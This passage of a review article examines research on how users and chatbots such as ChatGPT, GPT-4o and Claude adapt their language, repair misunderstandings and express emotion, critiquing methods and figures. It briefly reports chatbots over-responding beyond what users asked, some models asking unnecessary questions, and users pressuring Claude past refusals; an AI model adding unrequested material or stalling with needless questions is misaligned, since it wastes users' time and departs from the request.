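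People may also choose words they think their partner will understand. In older experiments, people adapted their language to computers more than to other people, and *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) attributes this to a belief that computers were limited. A fluent chatbot gives users less reason to simplify. In a 2025 experiment with spoken dialogue, people copied the same partner's grammar less when they believed the partner was artificial. Users could therefore adapt to a chatbot more than to a person, less, or about as much, depending on which cause dominates.

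### Whether a word in one turn makes it likelier in the next

Blevins measures accommodation with a formula from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, who applied it to film dialogue. For a speaker B replying to a speaker A, and a feature such as negation:

accommodation = P(B's reply has the feature, given that A's turn had it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

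Suppose B replies 100 times and uses a negation, such as "not" or "never", in 50 of those replies. Thirty of the replies follow a turn in which A used a negation, and B uses a negation in 20 of those 30. The score is 20/30 − 50/100 = 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167. A score of 0 would mean A's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean B used negations less often than usual after A had used one.

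Blevins applied this to 5,000 English WildChat conversations of two to ten exchanges. The features were the 100 most common nouns in each collection and nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which people choose with little thought.

| Speaker | Function words, average | Negations only | Nouns, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
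| Users in WildChat | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| Speakers in DailyDialog | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Ubuntu, person asking | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu, person helping | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

On average, a user was 3.5 percentage points more likely than usual to use a class of function words if ChatGPT had just used it, which is close to the human baselines. ChatGPT's score on this measure was about twice the users' for function words and three times theirs for nouns. The gap appeared in all eight languages that Blevins studied, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, with ChatGPT scoring 95% to 213% higher than users on function words and 214% to 330% higher on nouns. Blevins concludes that people adapt to ChatGPT's language much as they would to another person's, and that ChatGPT adapts to theirs excessively.

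ChatGPT's lead could come partly from its longer replies. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues took from WildChat, the median prompt had 18 tokens and the median reply 271. A longer turn is more likely to contain any given word, and the formula gives a higher score to the speaker who uses a word more often.

For example, suppose that in 100 exchanges the word "file" appears in 10 of a user's prompts and 30 of ChatGPT's replies. Nine of the 10 prompts get a reply that contains "file", and nine of the 30 replies lead to another prompt that contains it. The overlap is the same in both directions, but the scores are very different:

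- **ChatGPT:** 9/10 − 30/100 = 0.60
- **User:** 9/30 − 10/100 = 0.20

ChatGPT scores three times as high because it uses the word three times as often. Whenever the overlap is equal in both directions, the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the two speakers' rates of use. Blevins found a ratio of 3.1 for nouns but doesn't report how often each side used them, so readers can't tell from the noun scores how much of the gap is accommodation. The results for separate word classes seem to fit an effect of message length. Prepositions appear in most messages of any length, and ChatGPT's score for them is only 22% higher than the users'. Short prompts often lack a negation, and ChatGPT's score for negations is 164% higher.

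*Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions* (Bhatt and Rios, 2021) applied the same formula to older chatbots and noted the same weakness, that it assumes messages of similar length. *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) showed how much length can matter even between people. Long turns tend to get long replies, and long turns contain more words of every kind, so two speakers could seem to accommodate each other even on words whose second letter is "r". The paper used a different measure of accommodation on US Supreme Court hearings and found that allowing for length cut the lawyers' accommodation to the judges by a factor of almost five for articles and almost seven for impersonal pronouns. Most of the gap between the lawyers' and judges' accommodation, which earlier work had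 taken as a sign of the lawyers' lower status, also disappeared. Some accommodation on personal pronouns remained.

ChatGPT might also score higher because of its role, since an answer to a question about a file will naturally mention the file. The Ubuntu results count against this, because the people giving help scored almost the same as the people asking for it. But the two groups' messages were also about equally short, so these results don't rule out message length as an explanation for ChatGPT's higher score.

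Chen and colleagues' method gives firmer evidence that the model adapts to the user's language more than the user adapts to the model's. They studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. They compared how often ten classes of function words occurred in each turn and in the partner's previous turn. As a baseline, they compared each turn with a random turn from the partner's side of a different conversation. GPT-4o's replies were 0.068 more similar to their own user's last message than to a random user's, while users' messages were 0.037 more similar to GPT-4o's previous reply than to a random reply.

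This measure compares rates of use, and the similarity between two turns is the same whichever came first, so it doesn't favour the speaker who writes more. The model still scored 1.8 times as high as the user, close to Blevins's ratio for function words. The model's score happens to be 0.068 in both studies, but the scales are different. The model's lead on function words therefore looks real, while its much larger lead on nouns remains in doubt. Even the lead on function words may not be imitation, because a reply has to address the prompt, while the user's next prompt can change the subject.

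### Whether a person would have copied less

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested directly whether models adopt the other speaker's language more than people do. They compared 16 versions of two open model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, with people at the same point in the same conversation. Each model read at least the first five turns of a dialogue from DailyDialog, a film script or a radio interview, then wrote the next turn in place of the original speaker. Replies were limited to 40 tokens, which prevented the long answers that complicate the WildChat results.

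The models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the original speakers had in 38 of 48 combinations of model and collection. But the chatbot versions, which were trained to follow instructions, mostly reused less than the raw versions, which were trained only to continue text. The Llama chatbots reused function words at close to the human rate, and the Gemma chatbots often reused them less than people did. However, the chatbot versions repeated more proper names than people did.

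So chatbots don't always show the excess that ChatGPT shows in WildChat. However, the dialogues contained few requests like those people send to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT wasn't among the models. Blevins and colleagues think that models accommodate because they learn by continuing documents, most of which have one author and a consistent style. If so, models should accommodate even without a human partner, and Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, did find that two models talking to each other became more alike in grammar.

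A high similarity score doesn't always mean that a speaker is responding to the partner. Two people who both use many articles will resemble each other even if they have never spoken. In one comparison by Blevins and colleagues, the largest raw Llama model rarely used quantifiers such as "some", whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most of the human turns had none either, so the model looked accommodating because it used so few. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) makes this distinction for grammar. Chatbot models shared more sentence structures with the preceding human turn than people did, but that turn didn't increase the reuse of its structures more in the models than in people.

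### How much neighbouring turns resemble each other

Mitiaeva and Xiao measure how similar each turn is to the one before it, without asking whether a feature in the first made it likelier in the second. Their score is the average of four similarities, each normally between 0 and 1:

*A* = (words + function words + courtesy + emotion) / 4

- **Words:** the number of different words that appear in both turns, divided by the number that appear in either.
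- **Function words:** 1 − |*f*₁ − *f*₂| / (*f*₁ + *f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of function words in the two turns. For shares of 40% and 50%, this is 1 − 10/90 = 0.89.
- **Courtesy:** the same formula applied to the combined rate of hedges, "please", thanks, apologies and affirmations such as "yes".
- **Emotion:** 1 minus the difference between the turns' scores for positive or negative feeling.

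Mitiaeva and Xiao calculated this score for 15,881 WildChat conversations between users and ChatGPT, and for 10,784 from Topical-Chat, in which paid workers chat with each other about assigned topics. In both collections, the score fell steeply over the first 10% to 20% of a conversation. It then levelled off between people but kept falling between users and ChatGPT. They take this as evidence that people keep adjusting to each other and that conversations with ChatGPT lack this mutual adaptation.

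This result may not contradict Blevins's finding that ChatGPT accommodates too much, because length affects the two measures in opposite ways. Suppose a prompt has ten words, all different, and ChatGPT writes a 200-word reply that contains 120 different words, including all ten from the prompt. The word similarity is 10/120, or 0.08. A reply of ten different words that includes only five of the prompt's words scores 5/15, or 0.33. Blevins's method counts the long reply as having used every word in the prompt, which raises ChatGPT's accommodation score.

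Length could also explain why the score keeps falling. Schneider and colleagues found that prompts get shorter as a conversation goes on. A shorter prompt shares a smaller fraction of the combined vocabulary with a long reply. Length affects Topical-Chat scores less because the two partners write turns of similar length, averaging 63 and 60 words in Mitiaeva and Xiao's data. ChatGPT's turns averaged 1,008 words and the users' 516.

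Mitiaeva and Xiao's check for turn length doesn't settle this, because they applied it only to a later analysis of which features predict accommodation, not to the fall itself.

The fall is also small, and ChatGPT's overall score went down in only 56% of conversations and up in 44%. People's accommodation didn't level off on every component. In Topical-Chat, the second speaker's word similarity fell in 60% of conversations, a stronger trend than ChatGPT's on the same component.

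### Whether the two sides grow closer

Three studies have followed accommodation through WildChat conversations, and they disagree about its direction.

| Study | With ChatGPT | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Blevins | no consistent trend in either speaker | flat, except that noun scores fall in DailyDialog |
| Mitiaeva and Xiao | keeps falling | falls, then levels off |
| Chen and colleagues | users move slightly closer, the model stays level | moves slightly apart |

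The findings of Blevins and those of Chen and colleagues may be compatible. Blevins notes that a user who accommodates by the same small amount at every turn could still become more like ChatGPT, because the effects add up. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o made most of its adjustment in its first reply, which was 0.171 more similar to its own user's prompt than to a random user's. Over the next ten replies, that difference averaged 0.068. A similar early drop might explain part of the steep initial fall that Mitiaeva and Xiao observed.

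Users moved only slightly towards GPT-4o's language. Their messages became more similar to the model's in 50.2% of conversations, and the change was limited to "I" and "you" words. It was absent in coding conversations and strongest in those that didn't fit the categories of coding, creative writing, factual questions or advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that users gradually presented themselves in a style closer to the model's. They argue that simple priming would also have affected articles and prepositions.

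Users wrote fewer "I" words as the conversation went on, and GPT-4o wrote few throughout, so the two became more alike. Chen and colleagues found the same decline in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, where a chatbot can't be the cause. People may simply talk about themselves less once they have explained why they are there.

Similar rates of "you" are even harder to interpret, because the word refers to a different person for each speaker. When ChatGPT writes "you could add a table" and the user writes "can you add one?", both use "you", but neither has copied the other. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) found accommodation on "I" words but not on "you" words in tweets between people.

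Switchboard is also a poor comparison for typed conversation. Its turns average 18 tokens, and many are listening noises such as "uh-huh". A long story followed by "uh-huh" will score as very dissimilar even if the two people are getting on well. Chen and colleagues say they would need written conversations between people to tell whether the difference comes from the chatbot.

Conversation length can also affect the comparison. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) found that accommodation on function words was more common in longer Reddit threads, up to about 30 or 40 comments. Topical-Chat required at least 20 turns, while WildChat users could stop at any time, so conversations that were going badly are more likely to have ended early in WildChat.

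### Hedging, steering and moral language

Mitiaeva and Xiao also tested which features of a turn predict more accommodation in the next one. They fitted one regression to ChatGPT's turns and another to the second speaker's turns in Topical-Chat. Both controlled for how similar the previous turns had been. A positive coefficient means the feature was associated with more accommodation in the next turn.

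| Feature of the turn | ChatGPT's turns | People's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging and other softening | −0.470 | +0.303 |
| Giving the partner room to steer | +0.416 | +0.204 |
| Structure, such as reasons, questions and conjunctions | −0.473 | −0.131 |
| Language about authority | −0.135 | −0.194 |
| Language about purity | +0.160 | −0.113 |

Giving the partner room to steer, for example by asking "Should I call someone for you?", was associated with more accommodation in both collections. Softening was associated with more accommodation between people but less after ChatGPT's turns. Mitiaeva and Xiao see this as a sign that social signals that help people cooperate can have the opposite effect when they come from an AI.

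Mitiaeva and Xiao's measure of courtesy could produce at least part of that reversal. Courtesy similarity is 1 if neither turn contains any of the markers and 0 if only one does. If ChatGPT hedges and the user replies "make it shorter", the courtesy score is 0. Without the hedge, it would be 1 and the overall score would be 0.25 higher. Most users write few courtesies to chatbots, so ChatGPT's hedges would often go unmatched. Two people making small talk are more likely to answer a hedge with a hedge or a "yes". This explanation assumes that the score compares ChatGPT's turn with the user's reply to it, as their discussion implies.

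ChatGPT also tends to apologise when it has made a mistake or refused a request. The user is then likely to complain or try again, whatever the tone of the apology. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding or removing hedges in otherwise identical replies.

The signs of the coefficients are more informative than their sizes. Mitiaeva and Xiao say that structure is linked about four times as strongly with lower accommodation for ChatGPT as for people, because −0.473 is almost four times −0.131. But these coefficients are unstandardised, so each gives the effect of raising the feature by one full unit. For softening, one unit would be one marker for every word in the turn, which never happens. The practical effect depends on how much the feature varies, and rates probably vary much less between turns of a thousand words than between turns of sixty. If structure varied a quarter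 as much in ChatGPT's turns as in people's, its typical effect would be about the same in both.

Ordinary changes have tiny effects. The regression predicts the log-odds of the accommodation score. On the original scale, starting from a score of 0.5, one more hedge in a 63-word human turn would raise the prediction to about 0.501, and one more hedge in a 1,008-word ChatGPT turn would lower it to about 0.4999. With 218,148 ChatGPT turns in the analysis, even very small effects can be statistically significant.

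The same caution applies to how strongly each score depends on the one before. Mitiaeva and Xiao found that this dependence was nine times as strong with ChatGPT (0.084) as between people (0.009), and concluded that a conversation with ChatGPT tends to stay at the level where it began. But both figures are low, and if the previous score were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the predicted next score with ChatGPT would rise from 0.50 to 0.53.

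The two collections differed most clearly in moral language. ChatGPT's turns scored higher than the users' on all five values the classifier measures: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.052 for loyalty and 0.046 for authority. In Topical-Chat, the gaps between the two human speakers were 0.003 and 0.001. Moral language between people also increased towards the middle of a conversation, while ChatGPT's stayed at about the same level throughout. GPT-3.5 used the most moral language and GPT-4.1 Mini the least.

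Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that chatbots present themselves as moral authorities, but much of the moral language they measured probably belongs to texts that users asked for. If somebody requests a speech about team spirit or a story about a loyal knight, the reply will score high on loyalty even though ChatGPT isn't telling the user to be loyal. WildChat contains a lot of fiction, and the classifier can't distinguish ChatGPT's advice from a character's lines. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison on conversations in which ChatGPT answered a user's question in its own voice.

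The positive result for purity has a similar problem. Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret it as users moving towards ChatGPT's moral outlook. But their accommodation score covers vocabulary, function words, courtesy and emotion, and none of these measures whether the user came to share a moral view.

### Whether users adapt to a chatbot as they would to a person

Bhatt and Rios reached a different conclusion from Blevins about users. They studied chatbots from before ChatGPT, mostly entries in a competition whose organisers asked people to get to know the bot as they would a person. People accommodated these bots less on pronouns than the bots accommodated them, while in conversations between people the two sides accommodated each other equally on average. The difference was consistent enough to help detect bots. A classifier that used only the word classes in the human's messages, and how closely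 they followed the partner's, averaged 0.66 on collections it hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.48 for always guessing that the partner was human.

Bhatt and Rios think the main reason was that the bots often made no sense. One bot asked about a person's hair colour after they had already discussed it, then responded to the answer with "I know the feeling". The person wrote "What?", which contains no pronoun to match the bot's "I". Some people also tested the bot with questions such as "Are you a robot?", so they used "you" repeatedly in their own messages.

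Blevins suggests that fluent chatbots let people's usual habits return. This is plausible, but people's purposes also differed. The earlier participants were making conversation, whereas most WildChat users wanted something done. A site that assigns models at random could test the suggestion by checking whether people accommodate its weaker models less than its stronger ones.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested whether users adopt a chatbot's style. They had 312 people find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot based on ChatGPT, and randomly assigned each person a warm, encouraging version or a brief, businesslike one. The friendly version wrote more words per turn and used more positive words, but its users did not write longer messages than the other group. The researchers also found no clear sign that these users' messages were more positive or closer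 to the chatbot's style.

Within the conversations, people and the chatbot used some kinds of words at similar rates, especially numbers and personal pronouns. But the chatbot may have been the one adapting, and two speakers discussing the same route will need many of the same words. The random assignment is the better test of whether users adapt, and there was little sign that they do. An effect of a few percentage points would be hard to detect in short messages from 312 people, though, so this result doesn't refute Blevins.

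Accommodation by the chatbot may not make people like it more either. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either adjusted its style to theirs at every turn or kept a fixed style. People were less satisfied with the adjusting version and even rated it as less adaptive. Brandt and Wang suspect that the changes of style made it seem inconsistent. But their chatbot was set up to adjust its style, so the result may not apply to the accommodation that ordinary chatbots show without special instructions.

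## How misunderstandings are noticed and repaired

Two speakers can use very similar words and still misunderstand each other. Grounding is how they establish that they understand each other, which includes agreeing on what to call things. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) divides grounding into acts that researchers can count, and illustrates them with the prompt "Write a story".

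| Act | What might follow "Write a story" |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The chatbot signals that it has understood: "I will write you a story." |
| Follow-up | The user reads the story and builds on it: "Can you make it longer?" |
| Clarification | The chatbot asks whether the user also wants a plan for writing one. |
| Over-response | The chatbot supplies a plan as well as a story, without asking. |
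| Repair | The user corrects this: "Just give me the story, nothing else." |
| Reformulation | The user puts the same request in other words: "Please write a story." |
| Restart | The user leaves and makes the same request in a new conversation. |

Acknowledgements and follow-ups suggest that a conversation is going well, while repairs, reformulations and restarts suggest that it isn't. A speaker who isn't sure what the other wants can ask for clarification or over-respond by covering several possibilities at once. These categories can be hard to tell apart. "Can you make it longer?" counts as a sign of success, but a user who had wanted a long story all along could type the same words as a complaint.

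### Who corrects whom

Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every turn in three sets of English conversations. Two sets were chatbot logs, with 55,344 conversations from WildChat (one per user) and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The third, a human baseline, was 490 staged dialogues from MultiWOZ between a "tourist" and a booking service.

| | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
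| User's turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| User's turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up, but the humans in that comparison are the chatbots' own users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots, so the abstract's figures don't show that a chatbot asks for clarification less often than a person in its place would. Unlike the chatbots, the human assistants seldom said more than the user had asked for. They also made a larger share of the follow-ups, and users corrected them only a sixth as often.

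A rate of 2% could still be too low for a chatbot, because its users make vaguer requests. The worker playing the tourist has a list of requirements, while a WildChat user may ask for a cover letter without mentioning the job. Booking a train also involves obvious questions, such as which day the tourist wants to travel, which probably explains many of the human assistants' follow-ups. And since the trip isn't real, the worker has little reason to object to a mistake. Some of the gap between 18% and 3% must come from these differences in the task.

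Repair looks far more common in ordinary talk. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues filmed families and friends chatting in 12 languages (*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, 2015). In 48.5 hours, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 3%, because it counts listeners asking speakers to fix something, which is closer to clarification in the table above. Many of the problems also came from noise or people talking over each other, which doesn't happen in a chat window.

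In the recordings, repair between people took little effort. Listeners generally asked the most specific question they could. "She had a boy?" takes more effort to say than "Huh?", but the other person then only has to say "yeah". On average, the question and the fix together were no longer than the remark that caused the trouble. A chatbot user often discovers a misunderstanding only after reading an answer many times the length of the prompt.

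The labels behind the chatbot figures are reasonably good for common acts and weaker for rare ones. Three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each collection and, after discussion and relabelling, reached an average agreement (kappa) of 0.71. Measured against their labels, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means finding every case and labelling nothing wrongly. But the 108 messages in this test included only seven clarifications and ten repairs. If the model wrongly labelled one turn in a hundred as a clarification, those errors would make up half of the 2%. Errors at that rate would matter much less to the 45% for over-responses, although people will disagree about how much a user "reasonably" asked for.

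Restarts, in which a user opens a new session by correcting or rewording a recent request, are harder to interpret. In WildChat, 10.7% of returning users' sessions began this way, with a request from the previous 30 minutes. However, this measure doesn't distinguish users who were dissatisfied with the first answer from those who enjoyed it and wanted another. For example, the WildChat user who sent the same scene about Natsuki thousands of times would have produced many restarts.

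Shaikh and colleagues also found that failures tended to cluster. The chance that a user's turn addressed a failure was 0.12 at the start of a WildChat conversation, and 0.30 if the user's previous turn had also addressed one. They describe this as failures compounding, but lasting differences between users could produce the same pattern. For example, if four users in five corrected the chatbot in 5% of their turns and the fifth did so in 40%, the overall rate would be 12% and the rate after a correction would be 28%, even if no correction affected the next. In either case, a chatbot can treat an early correction as a sign that more are likely.

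### Predicting when a chatbot should ask

Some prompts are so vague that almost any answer will need correcting. Shaikh and colleagues tried to identify them in advance by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on WildChat conversations in which each prompt was tagged with what the user did next. The trained model estimates from a new prompt alone whether the user will build on the answer, correct it, seek clarification or do none of these, but its predictions are weak. Given one prompt that led to a particular act and one that didn't, it ranks the first as more likely to lead to it about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

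They used the forecaster's most confident correct predictions to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 WildChat prompts in four groups of about equal size:

- **The user built on the answer.** One wrote "1 week out from my powerlifting meet and i'm not prepared". The chatbot should ask a follow-up question.
- **The user corrected the answer.** One wrote "I need to remove a heart". The chatbot should ask for clarification.
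- **The user sought clarification.** One asked "What causes tailbone pain?" Here too, the chatbot should ask for clarification.
- **The user did none of these.** One asked for a specific conversion in the programming language Rust. The chatbot should just answer.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.2% on a test of 578 prompts, each of which called for a follow-up, a clarification or neither. Choosing at random would score 33%. The models were right on 96.1% of the 139 prompts that needed no question and 2.2% of the others. A program that never asked anything would score 24%. The models scored low because they hardly ever asked questions, rather than because they asked at the wrong moments.

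The proposed remedy uses the forecaster to decide when to instruct the model to ask a question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54.5%. But a forecaster of the same design, trained on different conversations, had selected the test prompts, so part of the gain may just reflect agreement between two similar forecasters. The score doesn't measure whether the questions would help anyone. Someone with tailbone pain, for example, might prefer a list of common causes first and a question afterwards.

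The newest model in that comparison dates from early 2025. Later tests, which use other tasks, suggest that the tendency to guess has weakened in some models but not disappeared. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to notice ambiguity or notice it and answer anyway. They used questions such as "Who played Annie?", which depends on which film version the user means. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the ten models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones. This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the models were given the questions to answer, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of the ambiguous cases.

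*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two specialised models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The researchers removed details such as a time period or a technical term from research questions, imitating the gaps they had found in real researchers' first attempts. All three agents most often wrote the report without noting that anything was missing. When they did note a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. The citations were about as accurate as before, but the reports met less of the original need. Reports with a stated assumption mostly lost more quality than those without one, perhaps because the agents noted only the worst gaps.

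Models can also ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. A single figure for how often chatbots ask for clarification would now hide large differences between models.

### Failures that users never mention

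When a user believes a wrong answer, the log contains no repair to show that something went wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such cases in 100,000 English WildChat conversations, using models much stronger than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that wrote the answers.

First, three models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a frustrated user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation had failed. A failure counted as visible if the user complained, corrected the chatbot or repeated the request, and as invisible if the answer was wrong or inadequate and the user didn't react. It counted as mixed if the user caught some problems and missed others.

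By these labels, 63% of the conversations failed. Of the failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves with the goal unmet. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind, and the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a wrong answer because it sounds certain.

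If these labels are right, a lack of complaints is very poor evidence that users are satisfied. Users showed no sign of a problem in 86,811 of the conversations (the successes plus the invisible failures), and 57% of those had failed. A company that trained on user feedback and counted every conversation without a complaint as a success would mislabel most of them.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations are. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to react in the chat. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people writing to each other on the forum often leave repairs unfinished as well.

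The overall failure rate is less certain. Users leave at the end of every conversation, satisfied or not, so the walkaway label depends entirely on the model's judgement that the last answer fell short. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well on which conversations had failed and how when both read the same summary of tags (kappa 0.84), but less well when they read the conversations themselves (0.62). Even a high kappa shows only that the two models judge alike, not that users would have agreed with them.

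Potts and Sudhof checked whether newer models fail in the same way by having four of them, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single prompts again. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Some of that drop may not be real, because Opus 4.6 was now grading its own answers and those of comparable models, and it might miss mistakes that it also makes. But the drop is too large to dismiss. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. When fewer answers fail, a user's silence is more likely to mean that the answer was good, even if users complain no more readily than before.

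The tags also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without a needed clarification less often than the original answers did (21.7% against 39.5%), but gave more than the user wanted more often (27.9% against 17.2%). These tags are among the least reliable in the study, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.10, so both differences need better evidence, especially the second.

### When users do respond to trouble

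Users in the Claude.ai study seem much more alert. Shao and colleagues defined friction as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction.

This is compatible with most failures being invisible, because the two studies count different things. A model looking for friction could easily miss a wrong answer that the user happily accepts, since it doesn't slow anything down. "Active" recovery is also a broad category, which includes pressuring Claude to get past a refusal. Users who notice a problem usually try to do something about it, but this is weak evidence of how many problems they notice.

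In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, problems on both sides compounded, typically when a user left something out and Claude then misinterpreted the request. Claude alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and the user alone in 19.4%. Users repaired the problem directly in 49.7% of these conversations and reworded the request in 22.3%. That works out to repairs in about a quarter of all conversations, which isn't comparable to the 18% for WildChat and Bing Chat because that figure is a share of turns. Restarts appeared in only 0.8%, but Shao and colleagues couldn't see when users opened a new chat.

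Shao and colleagues call friction productive if it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. For example, a programmer who goes back and forth with Claude over a bug may end up understanding the code. They found that friction was common in areas such as debugging and brand design, and that it was often productive there. The most successful user responses were challenging Claude's reasoning, which had a productive outcome in 81.5% of cases, and asking for something simpler, which had one in 80.3%. Correcting a factual error was productive in 76.8% of cases. Rewording a request without changing its substance tended to work less well.

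People can correct a factual error only if they already know enough to spot it, so successful corrections come disproportionately from users with some expertise. The definition of "productive" also favours corrections, since one that Claude accepts is a refinement almost by definition. These results therefore don't mean that everyone should challenge the chatbot more.

### When a question is worth the user's time

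*SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rules told models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user to clarify. Under these rules, a model should usually attempt the task, and stating an assumption may be better than asking a trivial question. The model should be more careful when a mistake is hard to undo, as with a payment or a message sent to the wrong person.

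The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. If *p* is the chance of guessing wrong, *c* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* > *q*

Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of misreading "Write a story", and skimming the wrong story takes 20 seconds. The expected loss is six seconds, less than most people need to read a question and type an answer. For a research report that takes half an hour to read, the same chance of error gives an expected loss of nine minutes, so asking first would save time on average. A human writer would ask even about the story, because writing the wrong one takes hours. Frequent repair may therefore be a sensible way to work with a machine that produces drafts in seconds. But the calculation assumes the user notices the wrong guess, and a user who doesn't may lose much more than 20 seconds.

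Models can also learn to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about vague software tasks, favouring relevant questions that the user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how many questions real people would tolerate.

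In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who got an immediate answer, and only 17% of them found the questions an effort.

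People also checked the answers less when the assistant had asked them questions first, spending an average of 55 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 81 seconds when it hadn't. Two of every three answers broke a requirement in the instructions, and people accepted 52% of these unchanged if they had been asked questions, compared with 39% if they hadn't. Those who had been asked questions also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), which is reasonable, since those answers now suited their preferences better. But they were most likely to miss errors on the points the assistant had asked about. For example, someone who had just said whether they would install the lock themselves was less likely to notice that the plan missed the installation deadline.

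## How users express emotion

Feeling understood presumably matters more to someone telling a chatbot about a divorce than to someone asking it which smart lock to buy. Researchers call conversations like the one about divorce "emotional" or "affective" use, but they use those labels for at least four different things.

| What researchers measure | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional words | "Write a heartbroken letter from a soldier to his wife" | word lists and sentiment scores |
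| A request for support | "Mum moved into a care home and I can't stop crying. How do I cope?" | model annotators that label the purpose of a conversation |
| Emotion aimed at the chatbot | "You're useless" or "You're my best friend" | detectors of insults or affection that check who is being addressed |
| Attachment to the chatbot | a user who chats every night and would be upset to lose access | questionnaires, or one person's records over weeks or months |

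A word list classifies the soldier's letter as emotional, although the user may feel nothing. It would miss "I haven't left my room since Tuesday", which contains no emotional words but may well be a request for support. Attachment is the hardest to detect from a log because it shows in a person's behavior over time. Someone who types "I love you" once may be joking.

### Emotion in messages to chatbots and to people

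Customers in Zhang and Yu's study were less polite to a chatbot than to human agents, but not clearly more or less emotional. Messages to human agents scored 0.9% lower on average than messages to the chatbot for the strength of feelings such as frustration or urgency, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time (p = .258). If Zhang and Yu used a standard test, the true difference probably lies between 2.5% lower and 0.7% higher, so a large gap in average intensity is unlikely.

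However, these messages were sent while the service was still working out what the customer wanted. A customer whose parcel is missing is probably just as annoyed whether a person or a chatbot answers. Any difference in emotion might appear only later, after the chatbot has misunderstood the customer twice.

In WildChat, ChatGPT uses more emotional words than its users do. Mitiaeva and Xiao counted positive words, negative words and swearing, and found that ChatGPT used about 1.5 more of these per hundred words than the user did. The two human speakers in Topical-Chat differed by 0.2. The effect size *r*, which is 0 if neither speaker consistently uses more, was .473 with ChatGPT and .058 between people.

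Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret this as the AI producing warmth. But the measure also includes negative emotion. Like their measure of moral language, it also counts the stories and speeches that users asked for. Text that users pasted in would also dilute any emotion they expressed themselves.

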